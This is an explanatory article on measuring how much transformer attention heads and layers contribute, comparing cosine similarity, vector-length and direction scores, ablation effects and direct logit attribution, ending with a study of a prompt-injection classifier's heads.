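# Measuring How Much Attention Heads and Layers Contribute in Transformers, and Whether Cosine Similarity Shows Which Layers Matter

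## What a head or layer adds, and three meanings of "contribution"

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers changes these vectors step by step, and the last version determines the prediction. Researchers want to know how much each part of the stack contributes. This is hard to measure because "contributes" has several meanings, and measurements that need little computation often disagree with those that need more. One especially popular measurement that needs little computation compares the vector going into a layer with the vector coming out, and counts the layer as unimportant if the two point in nearly the same direction.

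### A running sum of vectors

A token's first vector is its embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. The model then applies a series of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer contains attention heads that work in parallel, and only these heads carry information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then works on each position separately.

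Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes a second vector, the update, and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the token's vector as a channel, the residual stream, which does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. With e for the embedding, a for an attention update and m for an MLP update, the stream at the top of the model is

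h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

and every term has the same weight. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so its final stream is a sum of 193 vectors.

The attention terms split further into one vector per head. To compute its update at token i, a head first multiplies the stream at each token it can attend to by its value matrix Wᵥ. It then takes a weighted average of the resulting value vectors, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. It multiplies this average by its output matrix Wₒ, which brings the result back to the width of the stream. The head's update at token i is therefore Wₒ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ, where xⱼ is the stream at token j.

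Most code doesn't compute each head's update separately, because it is faster to join the heads' averages end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result. The attention update is therefore exactly the sum of the head updates, apart from any constant bias. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) still writes the update as this sum.

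The split matters for measurement because vectors can cancel. If one head writes (3, 0) and another head in the same layer writes (−3, 0), together they add nothing, although each update is sizeable. Cancellation may also happen across layers. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove earlier information by writing its negative.

### Length, direction and cosine similarity

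The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if a stream with only two entries is (12, 0) and the update is (0, 5), the stream has norm 12, the update has norm 5, and their sum, (12, 5), has norm 13. The update's relative norm is its norm divided by the stream's, which here is 5/12, or about 0.42.

Comparing the directions of two vectors requires their dot product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

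Two uses of cosine similarity are easy to confuse. One compares the update with the stream it joins, which gives 0 in the example, since (12, 0) · (0, 5) = 0. The other compares the stream before the update with the stream after it, which gives 144 / (12 × 13), or 0.92. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compare the update with the stream. They interpret a cosine of zero as writing something new, a negative value as erasing existing content, and a positive value as strengthening it. They also warn that this interpretation may fail where a model stores many features in overlapping directions, and that the cosine does not reveal new material when one update both erases and writes. The popular shortcut, the cosine score, is one minus the before-and-after cosine, averaged over tokens.

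### Why late updates look small

Most current models use pre-normalisation, which rescales a copy of the stream before each sublayer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The sublayer F takes the rescaled copy as input, but the model adds F's output to the original stream x, so the new stream is x + F(norm(x)). Because the division removes the vector's overall scale, a sublayer gets the same input from a stream of (12, 5) as from one of (24, 10).

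The first transformers used norm(x + F(x)) instead, which rescales everything written so far at every step. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that this design makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training, so the learning rate needs a careful warm-up. Pre-normalised models did not need the warm-up. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves the older design out of its analysis because modern transformers have replaced it.

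With pre-normalisation, nothing shrinks the stream back, so it tends to grow longer with depth, and an update of fixed length turns it less. Adding (0, 5) to (12, 0) turns the stream by about 23 degrees, but adding it to (120, 0) turns it by only about 2. Later layers could in principle compensate with larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the same effect as a shrinking share for any one layer. A small angle at a late layer therefore partly reflects the layer's position in the stack.

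Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Peri-LN* that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input, giving x + norm(F(norm(x))). The variance of the stream then grows roughly linearly with depth, whereas plain pre-normalisation allows exponential growth. An update's length in such a model depends heavily on the gain in the output normalisation, so comparing it with lengths in a plain pre-normalised model is risky.

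A few large models released in 2026 have changed how the sum is formed. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, learned weights combine the streams into one input for the sublayer, other weights distribute the sublayer's update across the streams, and a matrix mixes the streams. Each row and column of that matrix sums to one, so adding the streams together still gives a running sum, although each update now enters it with its own weight.

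Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, departs further from the standard design. Its layers retrieve earlier representations selectively, whereas a standard model accumulates them uniformly (Kimi, 2026). In the full form of this method, called attention residuals, each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier updates, and every layer has its own weights (*Depth Memory*, 2026). The same update can be a large part of one later layer's input and a tiny part of the next layer's, so it has no single share to measure. The change adds only about 4% to training cost and 2% to running cost (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*), so other developers may well copy it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

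### Size, direct effect and total effect

For a model with the ordinary sum, one can ask three things about any update in it:

- How long is it, and which way does it point? Answering this takes only the update and the stream around it.
- What does it do to the output by itself, while every other update stays as it was? This is its direct effect.
- What happens to the output if someone removes the component and lets everything after it recompute? This is its total effect, and researchers measure it by ablation, which means deleting the update or putting a neutral value in its place.

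The direct effect is a separate quantity because of how the model produces its output. The model normalises the final stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for each candidate token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so every update has its own share of every logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats this as a basic tool for finding which components are responsible for a prediction. The final normalisation complicates the calculation because its scale depends on all the updates at once. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds that scale at its value from the ordinary run, which makes the shares add up.

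The total effect can't be calculated from the sum alone. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the sum describes a run that has already finished. If one update changes, every later sublayer receives a different input, and because the sublayers are non-linear, their own updates change in ways that subtraction can't predict.

A toy network shows how much the three kinds of contribution can differ. Its stream holds three numbers, it has no normalisation, and it gives the right answer when the third number is above zero. The embedding is (8, 0, −3). Component A adds (6, 0, 1), and then component B adds (0, 0.5, 1). Finally, component C multiplies the second number by ten and adds the result to the third, an update of (0, 0, 5) in this run. The final stream is (14, 0.5, 4), so the answer is right.

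| Component | Update | Length | Direct effect on third number | Third number if removed | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 1) | 6.1 | 1 | 3 (right) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 1 | −2 (wrong) | 6 |
| C | (0, 0, 5) | 5.0 | 5 | −1 (wrong) | 5 |

The three measures rank A and B differently. A's update is more than five times as long as B's, their direct effects are equal, and B's total effect is six times as large as A's. Of the two, only B makes the answer wrong when removed. Ranking by angle, like ranking by length, would favor A, which turns the stream by about 12 degrees, while B turns it by less than 5. Someone who discarded the component that changes the direction least would therefore discard B. B's importance can't be determined from its update alone, because it depends on what C does with the 0.5.

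The direct effects add up to 7, the distance from −3 to 4. The total effects add up to 12 because they count C's five points twice, once for C and once for B, without which C would have nothing to multiply. Total effects are therefore a poor way to divide up credit, even though each one correctly measures the effect of removing that component.

B's total effect is larger than its direct effect, but a total effect can also be smaller. McGrath and colleagues give two circuits where the total effect is zero. In both, a component x copies an input u and a later component f responds, so the output is x + f. In the first, which they call erasure, f always writes −x, so the output is zero with or without x. In the second, an example of self-repair, f writes nothing while x is intact and writes u once x is removed, so the output is always u. Removing x doesn't change the output of either circuit,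 although x's direct effect is u.

Real models show something like both. McGrath and colleagues measured direct effects and ablation effects for every sublayer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts about facts. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. The researchers had expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect implied, since it might also break later components. After they ablated one attention sublayer, a later one often pushed harder towards the answer, while late MLPs that had been pushing against the answer did so less. The explanation is still disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal releases that opposition rather than causing the components to react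 to damage.

In large models too, a layer can make a relatively small update and still matter to the prediction. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative norm of the updates drops sharply around the middle of the stack and stays low until the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half also has little effect on the computations of the layers after it. Yet the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. The main measurements use only ten maths problems, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

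### Who needs a ranking, and what a wrong one costs

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, name two groups of users: researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who want to explain how a trained model works, and engineers, who want to make it smaller and cheaper by deleting the parts it can work without.

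Sen Sharma and colleagues recently identified 122 attention heads that carry information about a coding model's next step before the model writes any code for it. These heads were nearly enough for the model to carry out the step. It could still do so when the experimenters hid the step's description from about 93% of the heads in the upper layers, leaving only the chosen ones with access. But blocking just the 122 also left performance largely intact, so a removal test alone would have made them look unimportant. Blocking a wider set of 250 heads reduced performance sharply.

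Ranking layers wrongly leads researchers to explain the model wrongly. Earlier work scored layers by cosine similarity and concluded that mostly the same layers matter for every task. Hinostroza and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy dropped when they removed each layer, and found that the important layers differed a good deal from task to task.

An engineer who deletes an important layer makes the model perform worse. In the language model OLMo, layer 16 has a low cosine score, which suggests it is safe to delete, but removing it cuts accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Keeping a useless layer is a milder mistake because it only wastes computation. Engineers tend to discover a bad deletion because they test the smaller model before using it. A mistaken explanation of a layer's role doesn't routinely get such a test, so it can go uncorrected until somebody removes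 the layer and checks the effect.

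## Scoring attention heads by the size and direction of their output

Scoring a head by what it adds to the residual stream takes the least compute, because it needs only one forward pass and no ablation. The simplest scores use only the attention weights. Later ones also use the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply, and the newest add the vectors' directions. Most began as measures of how much one token contributes to a head's output at another, but some can be summed over tokens to score the whole head.

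All of them start from the formula for a head's update at token i, with the output matrix Wₒ moved inside the sum:

uᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ = Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ.

The vector vⱼ is token j's projected value vector. It is what the head would output if it gave token j all of its attention.

### Attention weights alone

The simplest score for token j is the attention weight Aᵢⱼ. The weights are easy to plot, and many researchers have read a large one as a sign that the token matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) point out in *Contribution Weights* that this reading assumes the value vectors all have about the same length and point roughly the same way as the output. Neither assumption holds in Llama 3.1 8B. The lengths vary widely even among tokens with equal attention, and the cosine between a value vector and the attention output averages about 0.01, which corresponds to nearly a right angle.

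The attention weights in every head sum to one, so their total can't be used to compare how much different heads write. Scores that use attention alone therefore rely on its pattern, such as how much of it goes to the first token.

### Multiplying attention by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector each token adds, ‖Aᵢⱼ vⱼ‖. They tested this on BERT, an older model that reads a whole passage at once and fills in missing words. Many BERT heads give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the separator adds little because its value vectors are short in most heads. Across heads and positions, the separator's attention weight and the length of its value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports an earlier suggestion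 that attending to the separator lets a head add almost nothing when it has nothing useful to collect.

A year later, the same group compared these vectors with the rest of the residual stream in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). They split the output of BERT's attention sublayer at each token into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then divided the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. Other tokens supply 97% of the output when measured by attention weights and 85% when measured by vector lengths. The figure falls to 22% when the calculation includes the residual stream, and to 19% when it also includes normalisation. BERT normalises after each addition, so these percentages don't carry over to today's pre-normalised models, but they show how much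 attention maps can exaggerate the size of an update. The calculation leaves out the MLP, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole layer.

The length of a head's output vectors can show that the head contributes a lot without showing what it does. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) matched each English word to the German word with the longest weighted vector, then compared the matches with a reference alignment. When they took the vectors from the step at which the model reads the English word, the best layer had an error rate of 25%, against about 30% for attention weights. They also tried the single head with the longest vectors on average. Its error rate was between 23.6% and 25.7% in four of five training runs, about the same as the best layer's, but 77.5% in the fifth. When they took the vectors from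 the step at which the model produces the English word, the head with the longest vectors had an average error rate of 87%, compared with 63% for the average layer.

Length also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both get high scores.

### Measuring distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, brought direction in with a method called ALTI. Let y be the output of the attention sublayer at one token, including the stream and the normalisation, and let tⱼ be the part of y that comes from token j. ALTI treats tⱼ as important if it lies close to y:

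proximity of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁)

Each token's score is its proximity divided by the total over all tokens. The subscript 1 means that lengths and distances are sums of absolute values, without the usual squaring. In BERT-like models, a few vector entries are huge, and squaring would let them dominate.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked words from the input and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. For a fair comparison with the length-only method, they also ran a version of ALTI that uses ordinary squared distances. This version did better than the length-only method on all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets. With BERT on short movie-review sentences, for example, confidence fell by 0.30 on average with this version, compared with 0.13 with the length-only method.

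ALTI implicitly assumes that the closer a part is to the output, the more it contributes, which isn't always true. A part that points in the same direction as the output y but is twice as long lies at a distance of ‖y‖₁ from it, so its proximity is zero. Because scores are cut off at zero, a token that opposes the output can also get the same score as an unrelated one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone add that distances don't divide the output into parts that sum to it.

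### Contribution weights

Their own measure does add up. It takes the weighted value vector of each token and asks how much of the output's length that vector supplies, counting only the component along the output's direction. With o for the output at token i, the contribution weight of token j is

cᵢⱼ = (o · Aᵢⱼ vⱼ) / ‖o‖².

It is positive if the token pushes the output along, negative if it pushes against it, and zero if it acts at a right angle. The weights sum to one because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products:

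Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = (o · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ) / ‖o‖² = (o · o) / ‖o‖² = 1.

Writing the dot product as two lengths times a cosine gives three factors:

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ).

The three factors are the attention weight, the norm of the value vector relative to ‖o‖, the norm of the output, and that vector's alignment with the output. Raw attention uses only the first factor, while Kobayashi's method uses the first two but does not divide by ‖o‖.

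The following example has one head, four tokens and vectors with two entries, and leaves out the stream and the normalisation. The four weighted vectors add up to o = (4, 0).

| Token | Attention | Weighted vector | Length | Share of total length | ALTI score | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.25 |
| P | 0.2 | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.25 |
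| Q | 0.2 | (1, −4) | 4.1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.1 | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.75 |

P and Q have the longest vectors, but these mostly cancel. R supplies most of the remaining output, although it has the least attention. The first token has half of the attention but reduces the output. Only the contribution weight shows this reduction, because ALTI gives the first token a score of zero, the same as P and Q.

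However, a contribution weight doesn't predict what happens when part of the sum is removed. Removing R shortens the output to (1, 0) but keeps its direction. Without P, nothing cancels Q, so the output becomes (3, −4), which is longer than the original and points 53 degrees away from it. P has a third of R's contribution weight, but removing it changes the direction far more.

### From tokens to heads

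If o is the combined output of all the heads in a sublayer, the contribution weights of all tokens in all heads together sum to one. Adding up the weights within head h gives a score for the head:

sₕ = (o · uₕ) / ‖o‖² = (‖uₕ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, uₕ),

where uₕ is the head's update. The attention weights have dropped out, so the score is just the update's relative norm times its alignment with the layer's attention output. The scores of all heads in a layer sum to one at each position, and averaging over positions gives one number per head. It matters that o is the combined output here. If each head used its own output, every head would score exactly one.

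If P, Q and R in the table were heads in the same layer, ranking them by length would put P and Q at the top, while ranking them by sₕ would put R there. The score sₕ is best used to compare heads within a layer, because a head that supplies 30% of a tiny attention update may add less to the residual stream than one that supplies 5% of a large update.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, had already used the same ratio on larger pieces of BERT. They split its output vectors into four parts: the embedding, the summed attention outputs, the summed MLP outputs, and the summed biases. The MLP part had a ratio of 0.4 or more in most layers, while the attention part never averaged above 0.3.

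### Testing the measures by removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures: attention, attention times value length, the same product divided by the output's length, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. They used Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K (school maths problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages).

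For each head, they averaged a token's score over its own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, letting the changes carry through to the layers above. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. If a scoring measure is good, zeroing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity sharply, and zeroing the lowest-scoring ones should hardly raise it.

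Contribution weights did best on both tests on GSM8K, for all four models and at every removal rate. The ranking was broadly the same on FineWeb-Edu, except for DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed its highest-scoring tokens. They also removed low-scoring tokens during question-answering and word-prediction tasks such as MMLU and BoolQ, using only Llama. The model kept its normal accuracy up to a higher removal rate with contribution weights than with the other measures. Each piece of geometric information added to the score improved the results, and alignment improved them the most.

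When the researchers ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer, the results were less stable and the advantage was smaller. This is another reason not to compare these scores between layers.

In the main comparison, the researchers also protected attention sinks from removal. These tokens receive a great deal of attention but carry little meaning, and the first token of a text is usually one. In an appendix, the researchers allowed the removal of sinks as well. Removing the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did gradual damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this against attention, because it ranks meaningless tokens above meaningful ones. But the test treats a measure as better if removing its top tokens does more harm, and by that rule attention did better. Contribution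 weights are the better guide to which *meaningful* tokens matter, but the appendix doesn't support the broader claim that they are the better guide to what the model needs. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed low-scoring tokens, because most of the measures had given its sinks low scores.

### Which factor matters most

The researchers also asked how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor accounts for. They multiplied together one or two of the three factors, fitted a line from the product to the full contribution weight, and recorded R², the share of variance explained. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on FineWeb-Edu:

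| Factors used | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens after the first, attention alone explains less than half of the variance, and attention with alignment explains 83%. For the first token, attention explains almost none of the variance, while length and alignment together explain 73%. The figures for GSM8K are very similar.

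The researchers conclude from results like these that direction matters more than length. That is true within each group, but when all tokens are pooled, attention with length (0.489) does better than attention with alignment (0.305). A likely reason is that the pooled data include first tokens, which receive very high attention but have short vectors, so any measure that ignores length greatly overrates them.

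The regression also can't show whether contribution weights measure importance well; only the removal tests provide evidence about importance. The weights are by definition the product of these three factors, so a regression on all three would give an R² of exactly 1 whatever the model did with the output.

### Why the first token works against the others

On average, the first token receives 71% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B but has a contribution weight of only 0.14. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the figures are 63% and 0.24.

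The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so when a head has no relevant information to retrieve, it puts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds little to the head's output. These value vectors are short, but they don't point in random directions. In the models it covers, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that their median length was between 5% and 30% of a typical value vector's in the same head.

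Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, while the others have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. They suggest that this opposition is useful because it offsets part of a drift in the head's output. A head usually gives small amounts of attention to many irrelevant tokens, and because those tokens' value vectors partly share a direction, their contributions add up to a drift in that direction.

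If so, a head's output should be shortest when the first token gets most, but not all, of the attention. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.2, the other tokens' have length 1, and the cosines are as above. If many other tokens share the remaining attention equally, the output is shortest, at about 0.14, when the first token gets 75% of the attention. At 100% its length is 0.20, because the other tokens contribute nothing for the first token's value vector to cancel. The researchers saw a similar dip in a Llama head, whose outputs were shortest when sink attention was well below 100%.

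One experiment tested whether the first token's vector matters to the model by shrinking it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and measuring perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, which suggests that the vector is more than a harmless place to put attention.

This is good evidence that the vector has an effect, but weaker evidence that it helps by opposing the others. Shrinking it removes everything it carries, including any component at right angles to the other tokens. Replacing it with a vector of the same length in a different direction would test the role of direction more directly.

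Other researchers interpret the sink's direction differently. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that turning each head's output towards the sink's value vector, without changing the output's length, consistently improved performance in models that process other media as well as text. The vector may therefore carry useful information of its own, although turning outputs towards it could also help by cancelling more drift. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes another view, that sinks are fixed reference points that organise the representations of all the other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some sinks have long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output at many positions, so attention to a sink isn't enough to show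 that a head is idle.

### How well the scores work for heads

Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed only tokens in their removal tests, not heads, so sₕ follows from their definition but hasn't been tested directly. They also ignored the sign of the contribution weights, so the tests don't show whether a head with a negative score is more or less necessary than one with a positive score of the same size.

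In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve scores for identifying inactive heads on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. On each input, they set the outputs of the heads that each score rated least active to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer, was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13.

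When the researchers used attention to the first token to identify inactive heads, they could silence 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within one percentage point. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could silence 12.2%. The gap was widest in the OLMo models; in the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 1.5% and 19.5%. Attention to the first token was slightly better in three models, so length isn't always the right choice. The researchers measured each head's output before the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink it, so the lengths they measured aren't exactly the lengths of the updates.

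*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads that focus on the first token, one at a time, had little effect on MMLU accuracy in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. This is consistent with the perplexity test, which altered the first token's vector in 29 layers at once, because a model may tolerate losing one head that uses the sink but not losing the sink everywhere.

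So a very short output is reasonable evidence that a head isn't needed on that input, but a long output is much weaker evidence that a head is important. Researchers still use it that way. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, defined a head's contribution as the length of its output and looked for heads whose outputs were longer on more story-like texts. If those heads helped the model process stories, removing them should have hurt its predictions more on those texts. But the damage correlated with how story-like a text was at only 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.13 in Gemma 2 2B and about zero in GPT-2. For individual MLP neurons chosen in a similar way, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.84. The heads may matter less for stories than the neurons do, but the result doesn't support using length to find the heads that matter.

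Adding direction doesn't fully solve this problem, because sₕ compares a head only with the attention output of its own layer. It doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output, or which way the head pushes the output logits. In BERT, size and use differed widely. Mickus and colleagues passed each of their four sums separately through the model's own output matrix and counted how many hidden or altered words it recovered. The matrix recovered 1.4% of them from the MLP part, which had the highest score in most layers, and 39.6% from the lower-scoring attention part. The MLP part still contained information about the words, since a newly trained output matrix recovered 53.8% from it alone. BERT's own matrix could use that information only in combination with another part of the sum, and recovered 48.8% when the constant biases were added.

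## Tracing a component's direct push on the prediction

Direct logit attribution shows which token's logit a head raises most, by converting the head's update into logits as if the update went straight to the output. It needs only one forward pass, so it takes little more compute than the scores based on size and direction.

### From an update to a difference in logits

The researcher first picks two tokens to compare, usually the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is Mary and the wrong one is John. The difference between two logits is more informative than either logit alone, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference also cancels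 anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general push towards predicting a name.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Take the update u that the component adds at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Apply the final normalisation, with its scale held fixed. For RMSNorm, this means dividing u by s, the root mean square of the complete final stream, and multiplying each entry by the learned gain g.
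3. Take the dot product with the difference between the two tokens' output directions, w₁ − w₂, which come from the unembedding matrix.

In one line, with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

direct push of u = (g ⊙ u / s) · (w₁ − w₂).

Suppose the stream has four entries, every gain is 1, Mary's output direction is (1, 2, 0, 0) and John's is (1, −1, 0, 0). Subtracting John's direction from Mary's gives (0, 3, 0, 0). The final stream is (4, 4, 2, 0), whose root mean square is 3.

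| Term | Vector | Length | Push on Mary | Push on John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 1, 2, 0) | 2.4 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Head A | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 4 |
| Head C | (0, −1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −1 |

The differences add up to 4, the model's actual preference for Mary. Head A makes the longest update but scores zero, because its update is at a right angle to the difference between the two names. It still raises both names' logits by 1.67, which may help them rank above words that aren't names.

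*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reports a similar split in a tiny model trained only on a symbolic version of this puzzle. One of its two heads wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other wrote mostly along their difference. If the two directions have equal length, their sum and difference are at right angles, so the first head gets a low score when the two names are compared. It should score much higher when the right name is compared with one that isn't in the prompt. A score of zero therefore means only that a head doesn't separate the two chosen tokens.

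On the tutorial's eight prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name by an average of 3.55 logits, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Only a few of the model's 144 heads made a large difference. Most of the push came from the attention in layer 9 (numbering layers and heads from zero), mainly heads 6 and 9. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 pushed towards the wrong name.

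### The cost of holding the scale fixed

With the scale held fixed, the shares in one example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) added up to within 0.04 of the true difference of 4.31 logits. But a component's share can still differ from the effect of removing its update, because removal also changes the scale. Head A, for instance, has a share of zero. Removing it leaves a final stream of (−1, 4, 2, 0), whose root mean square is 2.29 instead of 3, and this raises the preference for Mary from 4 to 5.24.

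Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. They compared each head's share with how much the output changed when they subtracted the head's update from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the recomputed effect. The gap disappeared in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

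The 49% figure was measured on the logit of the correct token alone, so it may overstate the error for a logit difference. Rescaling changes a quantity in proportion to its size, and the difference between the logits of two plausible tokens is often much smaller than either logit. For example, on one of the tutorial's prompts, the logits for Mary and John are 18.1 and 15.4, a difference of 2.7.

### Why early updates are harder to interpret

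The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the whole stream after an intermediate layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers were missing. In the tutorial, these predictions do not identify the right name until layer 7.

Earlier layers may still be useful, because they may store information in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't translate into the right tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the logit lens may be noisy in early layers. The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a separately trained translation for each layer, which converts that layer's residual stream into a form the unembedding matrix can use.

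Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objects that researchers then have to understand the trained translation as well as the model. Oskin's alternative, which needs no training, is to place a token at the same position in many texts and average the vectors that each layer's MLP receives there. Each layer's average is that layer's own direction for the token.

Oskin then checked whether these directions could reveal links between components in the middle of a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. Describing the earlier component with the unembedding matrix and the later one with its own layer's directions gave a correlation of −0.02, which would suggest no connection. Using the later layer's directions for both gave a modest correlation of 0.28, which shows that describing a component with the unembedding matrix can miss a real connection.

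In the same model, a vector Oskin added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while vectors added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Direct attribution is therefore most reliable for late components.

### Combining direct push with size

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined the direct push of a head with ALTI, the score based on distance from the output. They studied a 12-layer DeBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT, which labels prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. Injections are attempts to manipulate a language model into behaving in ways it shouldn't. The influence score of head h in layer k is

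Sₖₕ = Δₖₕ × Cₖₕ × αₖ.

- Δₖₕ is the dot product of the head's update with the INJECTION direction minus the BENIGN direction. This is direct logit attribution without the normalisation. A positive value favours INJECTION.
- Cₖₕ is the head's ALTI share of the attention output in its layer.
- αₖ is the layer's share of the contributions that all attention sublayers make to the stream.

If a head has a push of 2 and accounts for 30% of its layer's attention output, and the layer has a weight of 20%, the head's score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. The sum of all heads' scores is a weighted average of their pushes, so it is not the logit difference itself.

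The researchers calculated the scores on 30,000 prompts, two-thirds of them benign. The highest scores were mostly in the last two layers. When the classifier wrongly flagged a benign prompt, the signal for INJECTION rose abruptly near the end of the network. When it missed an attack, the signal for BENIGN rose late.

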